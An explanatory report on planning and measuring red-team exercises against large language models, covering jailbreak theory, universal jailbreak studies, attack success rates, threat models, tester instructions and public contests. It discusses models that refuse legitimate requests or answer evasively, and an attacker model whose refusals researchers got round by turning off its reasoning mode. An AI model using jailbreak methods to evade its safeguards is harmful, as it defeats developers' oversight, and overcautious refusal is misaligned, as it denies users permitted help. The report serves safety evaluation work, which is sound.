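# How to design and evaluate red-team exercises on large language models so that they measurably improve safety

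## What a red-team exercise is and what it can show

A red-team exercise is a planned, authorised attempt to make an AI system behave harmfully, to find or measure its weaknesses. In this report, the system is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from large amounts of it. Companies build these models into chat assistants and software agents. Testers, who may be people or other programs, send the system requests it should refuse and record its responses. The developer then uses the record to fix the system. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that every major developer said it did some form of red-teaming by 2024. It also reports no clear consensus on how to run an exercise or what outcome it should have. The lack of agreement on outcomes is probably more serious, because a company can find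 hundreds of failures and fix every one without making the system much harder to misuse.

### How a chat model comes to refuse, and why some requests get through

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers add refusals afterwards, and the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, lists the usual methods. One is further training on examples of refusals. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model until its answers score well. Constitutional methods use a written list of principles to replace some of the human rating. The Forum considers it an open question whether these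 methods can make a model reliably robust.

Developers therefore put other barriers around the model. A classifier, a model that labels text, can read the user's message or the answer and block it. Access rules determine who can use which abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets some users work without certain classifiers once its staff have checked their organisation's legitimacy and information security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several such layers on one recent model: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, stricter behaviour for accounts that look risky, limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and searches for abuse that has already happened. Each of these is a safeguard, meaning anything that reduces harmful behaviour. The target system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings, so the same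 model with its output filter switched off is a different target and may give a very different result.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks exist. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model's language training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered. Researchers still work with both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers new evidence of mismatched generalisation from attacks that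 combine several techniques. The attacks are based on the hypothesis that a model may resist each technique alone but fail to resist the combination. Classifiers have a similar weakness because they also learn from examples.

A universal jailbreak works, with small changes, on many harmful requests rather than just one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though experts were taking longer to find them in some models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The attacks found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under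 $300 each. They found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These results are compatible with AISI's because FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, AISI used specialists, and the two organizations did not test all the same models. A claim that a system resisted attack therefore means little without knowing who attacked it and how hard they tried.

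### Origins

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators who imitated attackers against classified systems and reported the weaknesses they found. AI developers took the name and much of the outlook from computer security. An important difference is that a flaw in ordinary software usually works every time or not at all, whereas a language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same message.

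Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, had one model test another. A "red" model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. When given a bland prompt for questions to ask someone, the red model produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the red model to provoke such replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one approach, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

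In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful. The workers held open-ended conversations, chose the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. The twelve were a plain model in three sizes, and the same three sizes under each of three safety measures. The simplest measure was a prompt containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Another, rejection sampling, generated sixteen answers and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The third was reinforcement learning from human feedback.

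Workers reported success in about 35% of attempts. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, and larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, but all of them still produced harmful answers. The 35% figure calls for some caution because the attackers rated their own success, and reviewers who rated a sample of the transcripts agreed only poorly to fairly on what counted as a success. The models are also small and old by current standards. The study's lasting contribution is its design, which combined live human attacks with a comparison of safety measures.

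### Discovery and measurement

Perez and colleagues tested the same chatbot with different sets of questions and got offensive replies 3.7% of the time with one set and more than 40% with another. Neither figure is the chatbot's overall rate of offensive replies, because that rate exists only relative to a particular set of questions. Both runs left little doubt that the chatbot could give offensive replies.

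An exercise can be used for discovery, which shows that a failure exists, and for measurement, which estimates how often it happens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe much red-teaming as an "existence proof" that turns up examples nobody had anticipated. They accept that many good exercises never produce a number, but they object when red teams report numbers without saying what those numbers estimate.

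Suppose a company asks a tester to find out whether its chat assistant will help with consumer fraud. On the third day, after about 600 messages, the assistant writes a convincing letter for tricking a pensioner out of her bank details. The letter shows that the assistant can produce such material, but reveals very little about how often it would. "One in 600" isn't a usable estimate, because the tester chose each message after seeing the response to the last one. If the tester sent the same conversation again 200 times, the assistant might write the letter once or 190 times. The approach might work only for this scam or, far worse, for every scam the tester can think of. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies draws much the same distinction between a model that once said something toxic and a recipe that repeatedly extracts harmful, accurate information.

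To measure how often attacks succeed, the company has to fix some things in advance. It lists the attack goals, each a specific harmful result, such as fifty kinds of fraud. It sets the number of attempts per goal, where an attempt may be a single message or a whole conversation. It also writes a success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful, and appoints a person or a model as the judge who applies it. If the judge finds that testers reached six of the fifty goals with one attempt each, the attack success rate is 12% under those conditions. If testers had ten attempts per goal, the rate would almost certainly be higher, though the assistant would be just as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues formally describe a success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by the true criterion for success, the distribution of goals, and the conditions of attack. Unless all three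 are specified, it is unclear what the percentage measures.

The two purposes also require testers to work differently. Someone looking for new failures should follow hunches and drop whatever looks dull, but this makes the sample unsuitable for measurement. Testers who work through a fixed list of goals will miss whatever is not on it. Even a very large search can miss things, so finding no failures is evidence only about the inputs testers tried. Ganguli and colleagues found through informal testing that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked as an attack, but this type of attack did not appear in the nearly 39,000 attempts they released. They also saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code.

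### Exercises and fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that evaluators give to every model, usually with automatic grading. Ofcom gives the example of a safety benchmark from the consortium ML Commons, which had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm when it was released in trial form in 2024. Because every model gets the same prompts, their scores can be compared. Red-team exercises are hard to compare with one another, as Ofcom notes, because testers adapt to the system they are testing.

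A red-team exercise adds an opponent who reacts, and this can change the conclusion. In earlier work on fixed test prompts, Anthropic's researchers found that the prompt with example conversations reduced toxic output, especially in larger models. When crowdworkers attacked the models live, Ganguli and colleagues found no discernible difference between the prompted models and the plain ones. They tentatively suggest that the fixed test prompts were less hostile than a person in conversation. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a related pattern in newer models, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on a fixed disguise, so a benchmark of known disguises would have given both models an almost perfect score. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted after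 each answer.

Benchmarks remain useful for tracking known problems with little effort, and the line between them and red-teaming is not sharp. FAR.AI's leaderboard runs one attack toolkit against every model, which gives results that can be compared across models. Both methods also depend on people's judgement about what to test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red-team datasets, and argues that they define what counts as harm through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics. A model can therefore do well on a test and may still cause harms that the test's designers didn't consider.

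### Find, grade, fix, retest

A red-team exercise meant to improve a system runs in a cycle. Testers find candidate failures, and a judge grades them against the success criterion to remove false alarms. The developer fixes the remaining failures by retraining the model, changing a filter or tightening access. Then testers attack again. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must check that the fixes have not caused new problems, and they regard an exercise without this loop as largely for show.

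A red team can retest a system in two ways. In a replay test, the team runs its recorded attacks again, unchanged. In an adaptive retest, attackers may change their approach in response to the fix. A replay test takes little effort and catches old weaknesses that have come back, but a system can pass it by learning to recognise little more than the recorded attacks. OpenAI used both kinds of test before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large change, but OpenAI measured it on its own test set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attack with its latest tools. The new rounds are better evidence in principle, but the overview gives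 no success rate for them.

A system that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also make false refusals, meaning it would decline legitimate requests. Ganguli and colleagues thought that rejection sampling did so well partly because those models tended to be evasive. Later work is more likely to report refusal rates alongside resistance to attack. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. The filters refused 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused should be smaller.

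The rest of this report therefore counts an exercise as improving safety only if harmful behaviour decreases under new attacks or in real use, with an acceptable level of false refusals. That level depends on the harm and on who uses the system. In the invented fraud example, the company could block every message that mentions a scam. This would stop the tester from getting the letter, but it would also deny help to a pensioner who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it really came from her bank.

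## Writing the threat model, the scenarios and the instructions

Whether testers find that harmful behaviour has decreased depends on what the company chose to count before testing began. Most of those choices follow from the decision the result will inform. A manager deciding whether a new model goes on sale needs a fixed list of goals and a pass mark, while engineers who only want ideas for fixes can do without them.

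A developer's usage policy usually addresses users, for instance by forbidding them to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting such a rule as a requirement that the system's safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out these attacks. A red team can test that requirement but not the original ban. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. It then describes its planned safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

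It is hard to decide what counts as "sufficient". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), introduced in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through one way to do it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, the developer must argue that its assistant, with safeguards, keeps expected large-scale harm below a threshold. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of the red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of work. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a smooth trend.

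A curve of this kind is more useful than a single percentage, because the developer can compare the effort an attack takes with the effort a real attacker would make. Converting hours of effort into expected harm is much harder, because it requires estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and what they would do with the answers. Red-teaming provides none of these estimates. For a less catastrophic harm, a company might reasonably skip this step and set a maximum attack success rate instead. It should still choose that maximum in advance, because a team that has already seen a rate of 9% will be tempted to conclude that anything under 10% is fine.

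### The attacker and the attack budget

A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they can do and how much effort they can put in. Effort is the easiest of these to leave vague. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how far AI agents assist with illicit tasks, criticises the usual success rate for leaving out the effort an attack takes. The study limits the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns within each strategy, then estimates how likely the attacker is to succeed within those limits. Separate limits are more informative than a total because twenty messages could be one long conversation or twenty single-message attempts, and a system may resist one much better than the other.

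The budget should also fit the attacker. Ten attempts may be generous for an unskilled person who wants to cheat a stranger, but they provide almost no evidence about an organised group that can keep going for weeks. A company worried about both needs two threat models.

### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model is often just a description. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model, which combines the three things that define a success rate: the success criterion *s*, the distribution of goals *D* and the conditions *C*.

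The success criterion takes a request and the system's response to it, and returns 1 if the response is truly undesirable and 0 if it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle" because it represents the correct verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates company policy. The red team normally has no direct access to that verdict during testing, so it relies on a judge, who approximates the criterion and makes errors.

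The distribution of goals gives the probability of each harmful request. It might describe what real attackers ask for or what the company most fears they will ask for. Testers work through a list sampled from this distribution, so whoever writes the list should be able to say what it represents.

The conditions cover everything else that governs the attack, including resources, constraints and information. One condition is whether attackers may develop their approach on the target or only on a different model.

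In the simplest case, the attacker sends one request and gets one response. The quantity of interest is then

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a request drawn at random from *D* and *R* is the system's response under *C*. The attack success rate estimates α. If each goal gets several attempts and one success is enough, α becomes the probability of at least one success, which is a different quantity.

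A good criterion has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus", which every judge could apply perfectly but which has nothing to do with safety. A more realistic mistake is to judge responses by their topic. An explanation of how ransomware works and a working piece of ransomware have the same topic, but only the program can lock a hospital's files. The example comes from *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), which describes how the company Scale AI tests models for its clients. Scale AI's graders ask what the user would still have to supply after reading the response. A user with working code only has to choose a target, but one with an explanation also has to write the code.

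Scale AI's graders also score the request separately, before they see the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. The same working scanner can then be rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Scale AI is a vendor describing its own practice, so this isn't evidence that the method works better than others. But writing the rules first takes little effort and removes an obvious source of bias.

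### How bad goals spoil a result

A goal is valid if doing what the request asks would meet the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods, with ten prompts for each of sixteen kinds of forbidden use. Even without any jailbreak, the prompts had "succeeded" 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least. In some categories, including adult content, the figure was between 80% and 94%. The prompts suggest that these rates reflect invalid goals rather than very unsafe models. One in the adult category asked for tips on using dating apps, and another asked how adult websites structure their subscriptions.

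Attacks succeeded most often in the category "political activities", at a rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI explicitly prohibited such use. Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the category's ten prompts against the policy probably in force at the time. The policy forbade performing or facilitating political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were harmless.

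The clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3, whose responses Chu and colleagues published as examples, refused it. Many of the other prompts asked whether the model *could* do something instead of asking it to do it. One asked whether it could provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents, and Llama 3 produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. Two prompts mentioned a campaign without saying it was political, so an answer about marketing would have been sensible. For both harmless prompts, Llama 3 asked for more information.

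If all ten prompts count equally, the one clear violation can contribute at most 10 percentage points to the success rate, so at least seven eighths of an 80% rate must come from borderline or harmless prompts. The individual classifications are disputable, because the policy banned "facilitating" as well as performing, and a strict reader might count most of the borderline prompts as violations. The share of valid goals in the category could therefore be anything from one in ten to eight in ten, depending on who reads the policy, which strengthens the argument for writing the criterion down first.

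Bad goals also distort measurements of improvement. A developer could train its model to refuse all ten prompts and report that the attack success rate had fallen from 80% to zero. Much of that apparent safety gain would be false refusals.

Even valid goals may not support every comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories. If a system fails more often on fraud than on hate speech, the fraud prompts may have been harder for the system to handle safely. The comparison makes more sense if both sets are samples of what users really ask, because the failure rates then estimate how often the system misbehaves in each category in actual use.

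### An invented example: consumer fraud

The company in the invented fraud example wants to know whether to release a new version of its chat assistant to the public. It writes the following threat model for its exercise.

| Item | Entry in the invented threat model |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the new version to holders of free accounts |
| Attacker | An adult with an ordinary account and no technical skill, who may copy advice from public websites but writes no software |
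| Attack goals | 300 in total: 100 phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or card details; 100 fake investment offers; 100 cases of impersonation, such as posing as a relative or a bank employee |
| Attack budget | Up to ten attempts per goal, each a single conversation of at most six user messages |
| Conditions | The version planned for release, with all its filters on; no account bans during the test |
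| Success criterion | The response contains material that the attacker could use on a victim after changing no more than names and contact details |
| Result that blocks release | Testers reach more than 15 of the 300 goals, or the assistant declines more than 6 of 300 legitimate requests on the same subjects |

The invented company chose the limit of 15 goals, or 5%, by judgement, and another company could justify a different limit. The second limit prevents too many false refusals.

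The equal split into three groups affects what the overall rate means. Suppose testers reach 30 of the 100 phishing goals, 10 of the investment goals and 5 of the impersonation goals. The overall rate is 45 out of 300, or 15%. If 80% of real attackers wanted phishing messages and 10% wanted each of the others, the weighted rate would be 25.5%. Both figures are correct for the mix of goals they assume, and the company should decide which one its release rule uses.

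Each goal becomes a scenario, a short description that the tester works from. In one good scenario for this invented exercise, the attacker wants a finished text message that appears to come from a parcel company and gets the recipient to enter card details. The attempt succeeds if the assistant writes a message that could be sent unchanged, whatever reason the tester gave for wanting it. It fails if the assistant only explains how parcel scams work, lists warning signs, or writes a sample visibly marked as fake throughout. Two people who read this scenario should usually agree on whether a response counts as a success.

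"Find out whether the assistant can help with parcel scams" would be a bad scenario. Like the political prompts, it is about an ability and names no harmful result. An assistant that replies "yes" and then explains how to report a scam has arguably done what the tester asked. A pensioner who has received a suspicious message might ask the same question. A reviewer could catch most such cases before testing by imagining that the assistant fully complies with each request and checking whether the result would meet the criterion.

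### What instructions do to the result

Testers also need instructions, which are usually less standardised than the goals. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, and then tested some of these in an experiment.

| Dimension | Range in the 228 exercises and methods | Treatment in the experiment |
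|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, to one named area such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line, to several hundred words | Recorded |
| Examples | None, to complete worked attacks | Recorded |
| Definitions of harm | None, to many categories with criteria for each | Recorded |
| Expertise | No requirement, to licensed professionals | Fixed |
| Target and access | Chat window on a text model, to programming access to a deployed agent | Target varied, access fixed |
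| Rules of conduct | Explicit limits on testers, to an order to ignore ethics | Carried over from the source text |
| Role | Attacking only, to separate attackers, judges and reporters | Fixed |
| Evaluation | Yes-or-no verdict afterwards, to a score that feeds back into the attack | Fixed |
| Format of findings | Free-form, to a compulsory template | Fixed |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks; a set number of queries, or a stop when results converge | Fixed |
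| Timing | Everyone together at an event, to unattended runs | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes and appeals to help AI safety; reward signals for software | Not applicable |

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three areas of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

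The same small model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each version, and an automated procedure refined them against five target models whose weights are public. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

Examples had the largest effect. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Success rates were higher with short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) than with medium-length ones (14.9%). Specificity made the smallest overall difference, with success rates of 18.3% for broad instructions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for narrow ones. All four effects were statistically significant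 in a regression that accounted for differences between targets, areas of harm and source texts, though the effect of definitions was only just significant (p = 0.042).

The averages for specificity hide opposite patterns for different harms. As instructions became narrower, the success rate fell steadily for autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and both narrower kinds about 5%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals, while broad instructions let the attacker find something less well guarded. This is plausible, but the harm itself also changed between levels. For autonomy, the broad instructions concerned people's control over their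 own decisions, and the middle ones concerned copyright. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of asking about a different harm.

Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harm area matters nearly as much as the choice of target. They estimate that a typical change of area shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. But the five targets were all fairly easy to attack, and three came from one developer, Mistral. When they added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the estimated factor for a change of target rose to about 5.7. Instructions can easily reverse a comparison between similar systems, but they are much less likely to make a well-defended system look weak.

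### Why definitions went with fewer successes

A formal definition tells the attacker what to look for, but Feffer and colleagues suggest that it also draws a boundary that may trigger safety refusals, whereas an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Only two of the five source texts, Meta's and the AI Security Institute's, contain definitions, so the comparison is between those two and three others that also differ in length, tone and rules. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the two texts may be worse at producing attacks for other reasons, and that definitions could help if everything else stayed the same. The effect of examples is also hard to isolate, because only the texts from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute contain them. The effect of definitions also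 depends on the type of harm. It was large for psychological harm (15.5% with definitions, 22.6% without) and absent for physical harm (13.8% and 13.3%).

Some of the generated prompts also asked for nothing harmful, so they couldn't succeed however weak the target was. The attacker produced a question about climate change and a request for a coffee-shop logo from the AI Security Institute's text, and the remark "I've been polite and friendly" from Meta's. Such prompts could account for part of the difference, but the other texts led to odd prompts too, and the published samples don't show how common they were for each text. The judge also marked a harmless response as harmful because GLM-5.2 had filled in a branding form with Red Bull's name and a description of its logo.

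In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the instructions changed the distribution of goals as well as the attacks, because the attacker wrote its own goals. A higher success rate may then mean that the attacker chose easier goals. Fixing the 300 goals in the invented fraud exercise removes most of this problem, though instructions could still affect how testers pursue them.

A replication with a frontier model gives mixed support. When the model was the target, definitions were again associated with fewer successful attacks (p = 0.006), but the attacks came from the same five texts. When a version of the model wrote the instructions and attacks, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a significant effect until the researchers removed the term for differences between source texts. They removed it because it overlapped with both properties, which is a real statistical problem,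 but the simpler statistical model treats thousands of attacks as independent evidence although there are still only five source texts. The effects had the same direction throughout, but their size, and whether definitions cause them, remain uncertain.

The exercise still needs a definition of harm, if only for the judge. A company could use a pilot to decide whether testers should read the full definition or a short brief with a few examples.

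### Software attackers and people

The experiment had no human participants, and Feffer and colleagues say simulations can't replace studies with people. Whether the results carry over to human testers probably depends on what caused them. The attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, refused to write attacks until the researchers switched off its reasoning mode. If alarming words in a definition led it to write milder attacks, the effect should largely disappear with human testers, who know they have permission. If it copied those words into its prompts and the target recognised them, the effect could carry over, because people might well copy them too.

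Research on people gives some reason to expect that instructions matter, but it doesn't settle which ones are best. Feffer and colleagues cite studies of crowdworkers in which clarity, examples and structure affected how well people did a task, and studies in which telling people to be creative helped or not depending on the rest of the instructions. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers four suggested topics, such as stereotypes about other cultures and help with a bank robbery, and encouraged them to make up their own. None of the suggestions concerned computer code, which may partly explain why nobody tried to obtain any. The workers may never have thought of it anyway, but examples that help testers succeed may also narrow what they try.

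*STAR* (2024) describes a way to limit that narrowing when the testers are human. Software fills in a general template with a different combination of parameters for each attempt, such as a rule to break and one or two demographic groups to target. Coverage then depends less on what each tester thinks of. The number of parameters is limited because testers have to keep them all in mind while they attack.

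The invented fraud company could use this approach for its 300 scenarios by varying the type of victim and the channel of contact. It could also give half the testers the full definition of harm and the other half a short brief with examples, then compare the two groups on the same goals. It should use the same instructions before and after the fix. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, results from instructions with and without examples differed by about seven percentage points, so a company that rewrote its instructions between two tests could mistake the effect of the new wording for an effect of the fix.

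## Choosing the testers, their access and their protection

The company in the invented fraud example has its 300 scenarios and instructions and now needs testers. It could pay crowdworkers a small fee per conversation, hire former fraud investigators for much more, or bring in security specialists who know a lot about getting past filters but little about fraud. It could also open the assistant to the public and offer a prize.

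Each choice would probably reveal different failures, but how different is uncertain. The public contests at the DEF CON hacker convention, Singapore's multi-country challenge and the government testing of Anthropic's filters did not compare two kinds of tester on the same system, with the same goals, time and access. Most entries in this table are therefore judgements.

| Testers | Likely to find | Main cost | Likely to miss |
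|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Common failures, in large numbers | Low pay per attempt, but a lot of checking | Harms that take special knowledge to request or recognise |
| Subject experts, such as chemists or fraud investigators | Answers that are dangerous because they are correct | High fees and few candidates | Technical ways around filters |
| Security specialists | Approaches that work on many requests | High fees | Whether an answer would work in practice; cultural harms |
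| People from affected groups | Insults, stereotypes and bad advice that outsiders overlook | Recruitment, workshops and work in several languages | Harms to groups that nobody invited |
| Public contests | Many varied failures in a few days | Organising the event and judging the entries | Anything that takes longer than a contestant's session |
| Bug bounties | Varied failures over a long period | Payments, and staff time to sort the reports | Weaknesses that pay too little for the work involved |
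| Government teams | Complex weaknesses, especially those relevant to national security | Deep access and close cooperation | Everyday harms outside their remit |

A company that can afford two groups should check how much their findings overlap. Suppose the fraud investigators in the invented exercise find 12 distinct weaknesses and the security specialists find 9. If the lists share 8, the specialists added only one weakness, and the company might save their fee next time. If the lists share only one, dropping either group would lose at least 8 weaknesses, and there are probably many more that neither group found. For a fair comparison, both groups need the same goals, hours and access, and the judges shouldn't know which group obtained which answer.

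### Public contests and what the prizes reward

The 2023 DEF CON contest was the largest public red-team exercise of its time. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and chose from 21 tasks of varying difficulty. Seven judges scored the entries, and winners received a graphics card.

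The organisers' transparency report followed in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprinted its executive summary. ITPro Today reported that contestants made 2,702 submissions. Judges accepted 76% of those meant to show faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules.

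The 76% is the share of submissions that the judges accepted, and contestants chose what to submit, exchanging about 61 messages for every submission. A chatbot could therefore score badly here and still get most sums right. Contestants also chose their tasks, and with 50 minutes and a prize to win, they had good reason to choose ones that looked easy. The contest showed that the models of 2023 made many kinds of factual errors, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they resisted a determined attacker, because 50 minutes is very little time.

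In 2024, the organisers changed the task from trying one-off prompts against several models to reporting flaws in a single model, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That model was OLMo, whose developers had published a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how it performs. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for the best single submission explains that contestants had to find flaws the card didn't cover.

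*To Err is AI* (2024) adds that a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports. The panel paid cash to contestants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's intended use, abilities or hazards. One strange answer would rarely meet that standard, so the rule encouraged contestants to look for a pattern and document it. The rule also made more work for the panel, and several of the paper's lessons concern how to staff a safety programme and handle the reports it receives. The two contests differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the prizes, but there are fairly simple reasons to expect one.

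Suppose the invented fraud company pays £50 for each goal that a tester reaches. A tester who finds one approach that works for parcel scams can earn £1,000 by applying it to twenty similar goals, and has little reason to look for a second approach. The company then has twenty examples of one weakness. If it pays only for the first report of each weakness, the tester has to find a different weakness to be paid again. Someone must decide whether two reports describe the same weakness, and testers will sometimes dispute the decision.

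Hourly pay avoids both problems, but the company also pays for hours in which testers find nothing. Those hours are still useful, because the company needs to count failed attempts to calculate a success rate. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report, usually doesn't give the company that count.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes bounties as producing many varied reports, and expert teams as better at finding subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. This division of labour is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for either claim. Whichever pay rule the company chooses, it should keep that rule the same before and after a fix, because a larger prize afterwards could attract better attackers and make a stronger system look weaker.

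### Language, culture and expertise

Singapore's government recruited testers for their knowledge of their own societies. According to the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries met on 5 November 2024 to test four models for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their countries. They produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. In December, more than 300 people from seven of the nine countries worked online to provoke the same kinds of stereotypes.

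In workshops before the event, testers had helped identify the three main concerns about bias in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends the same consultation for the guide that defines "harmful", so that the threshold fits what people in each country expect. IMDA and its partner, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, used software to group the English results by topic, but people had to go through the regional-language results, with feedback from the participants, so each added language means more manual work.

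The thousand successes can't be converted into a success rate without a count of failed prompts. The two phases offer the closest comparison here between experts and the public, but they also differed in setting, time available and number of countries.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leaked data. IMDA's spokespeople told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that protections that seem robust in English can fail when users change language or script, or use regional slang. Testers' language skills may therefore matter even for harms that have little to do with culture.

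Researchers who build red-team datasets seldom seem to draw on this kind of knowledge. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, all of whom had a background in computer science and 15 of whom were PhD students. A few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming.

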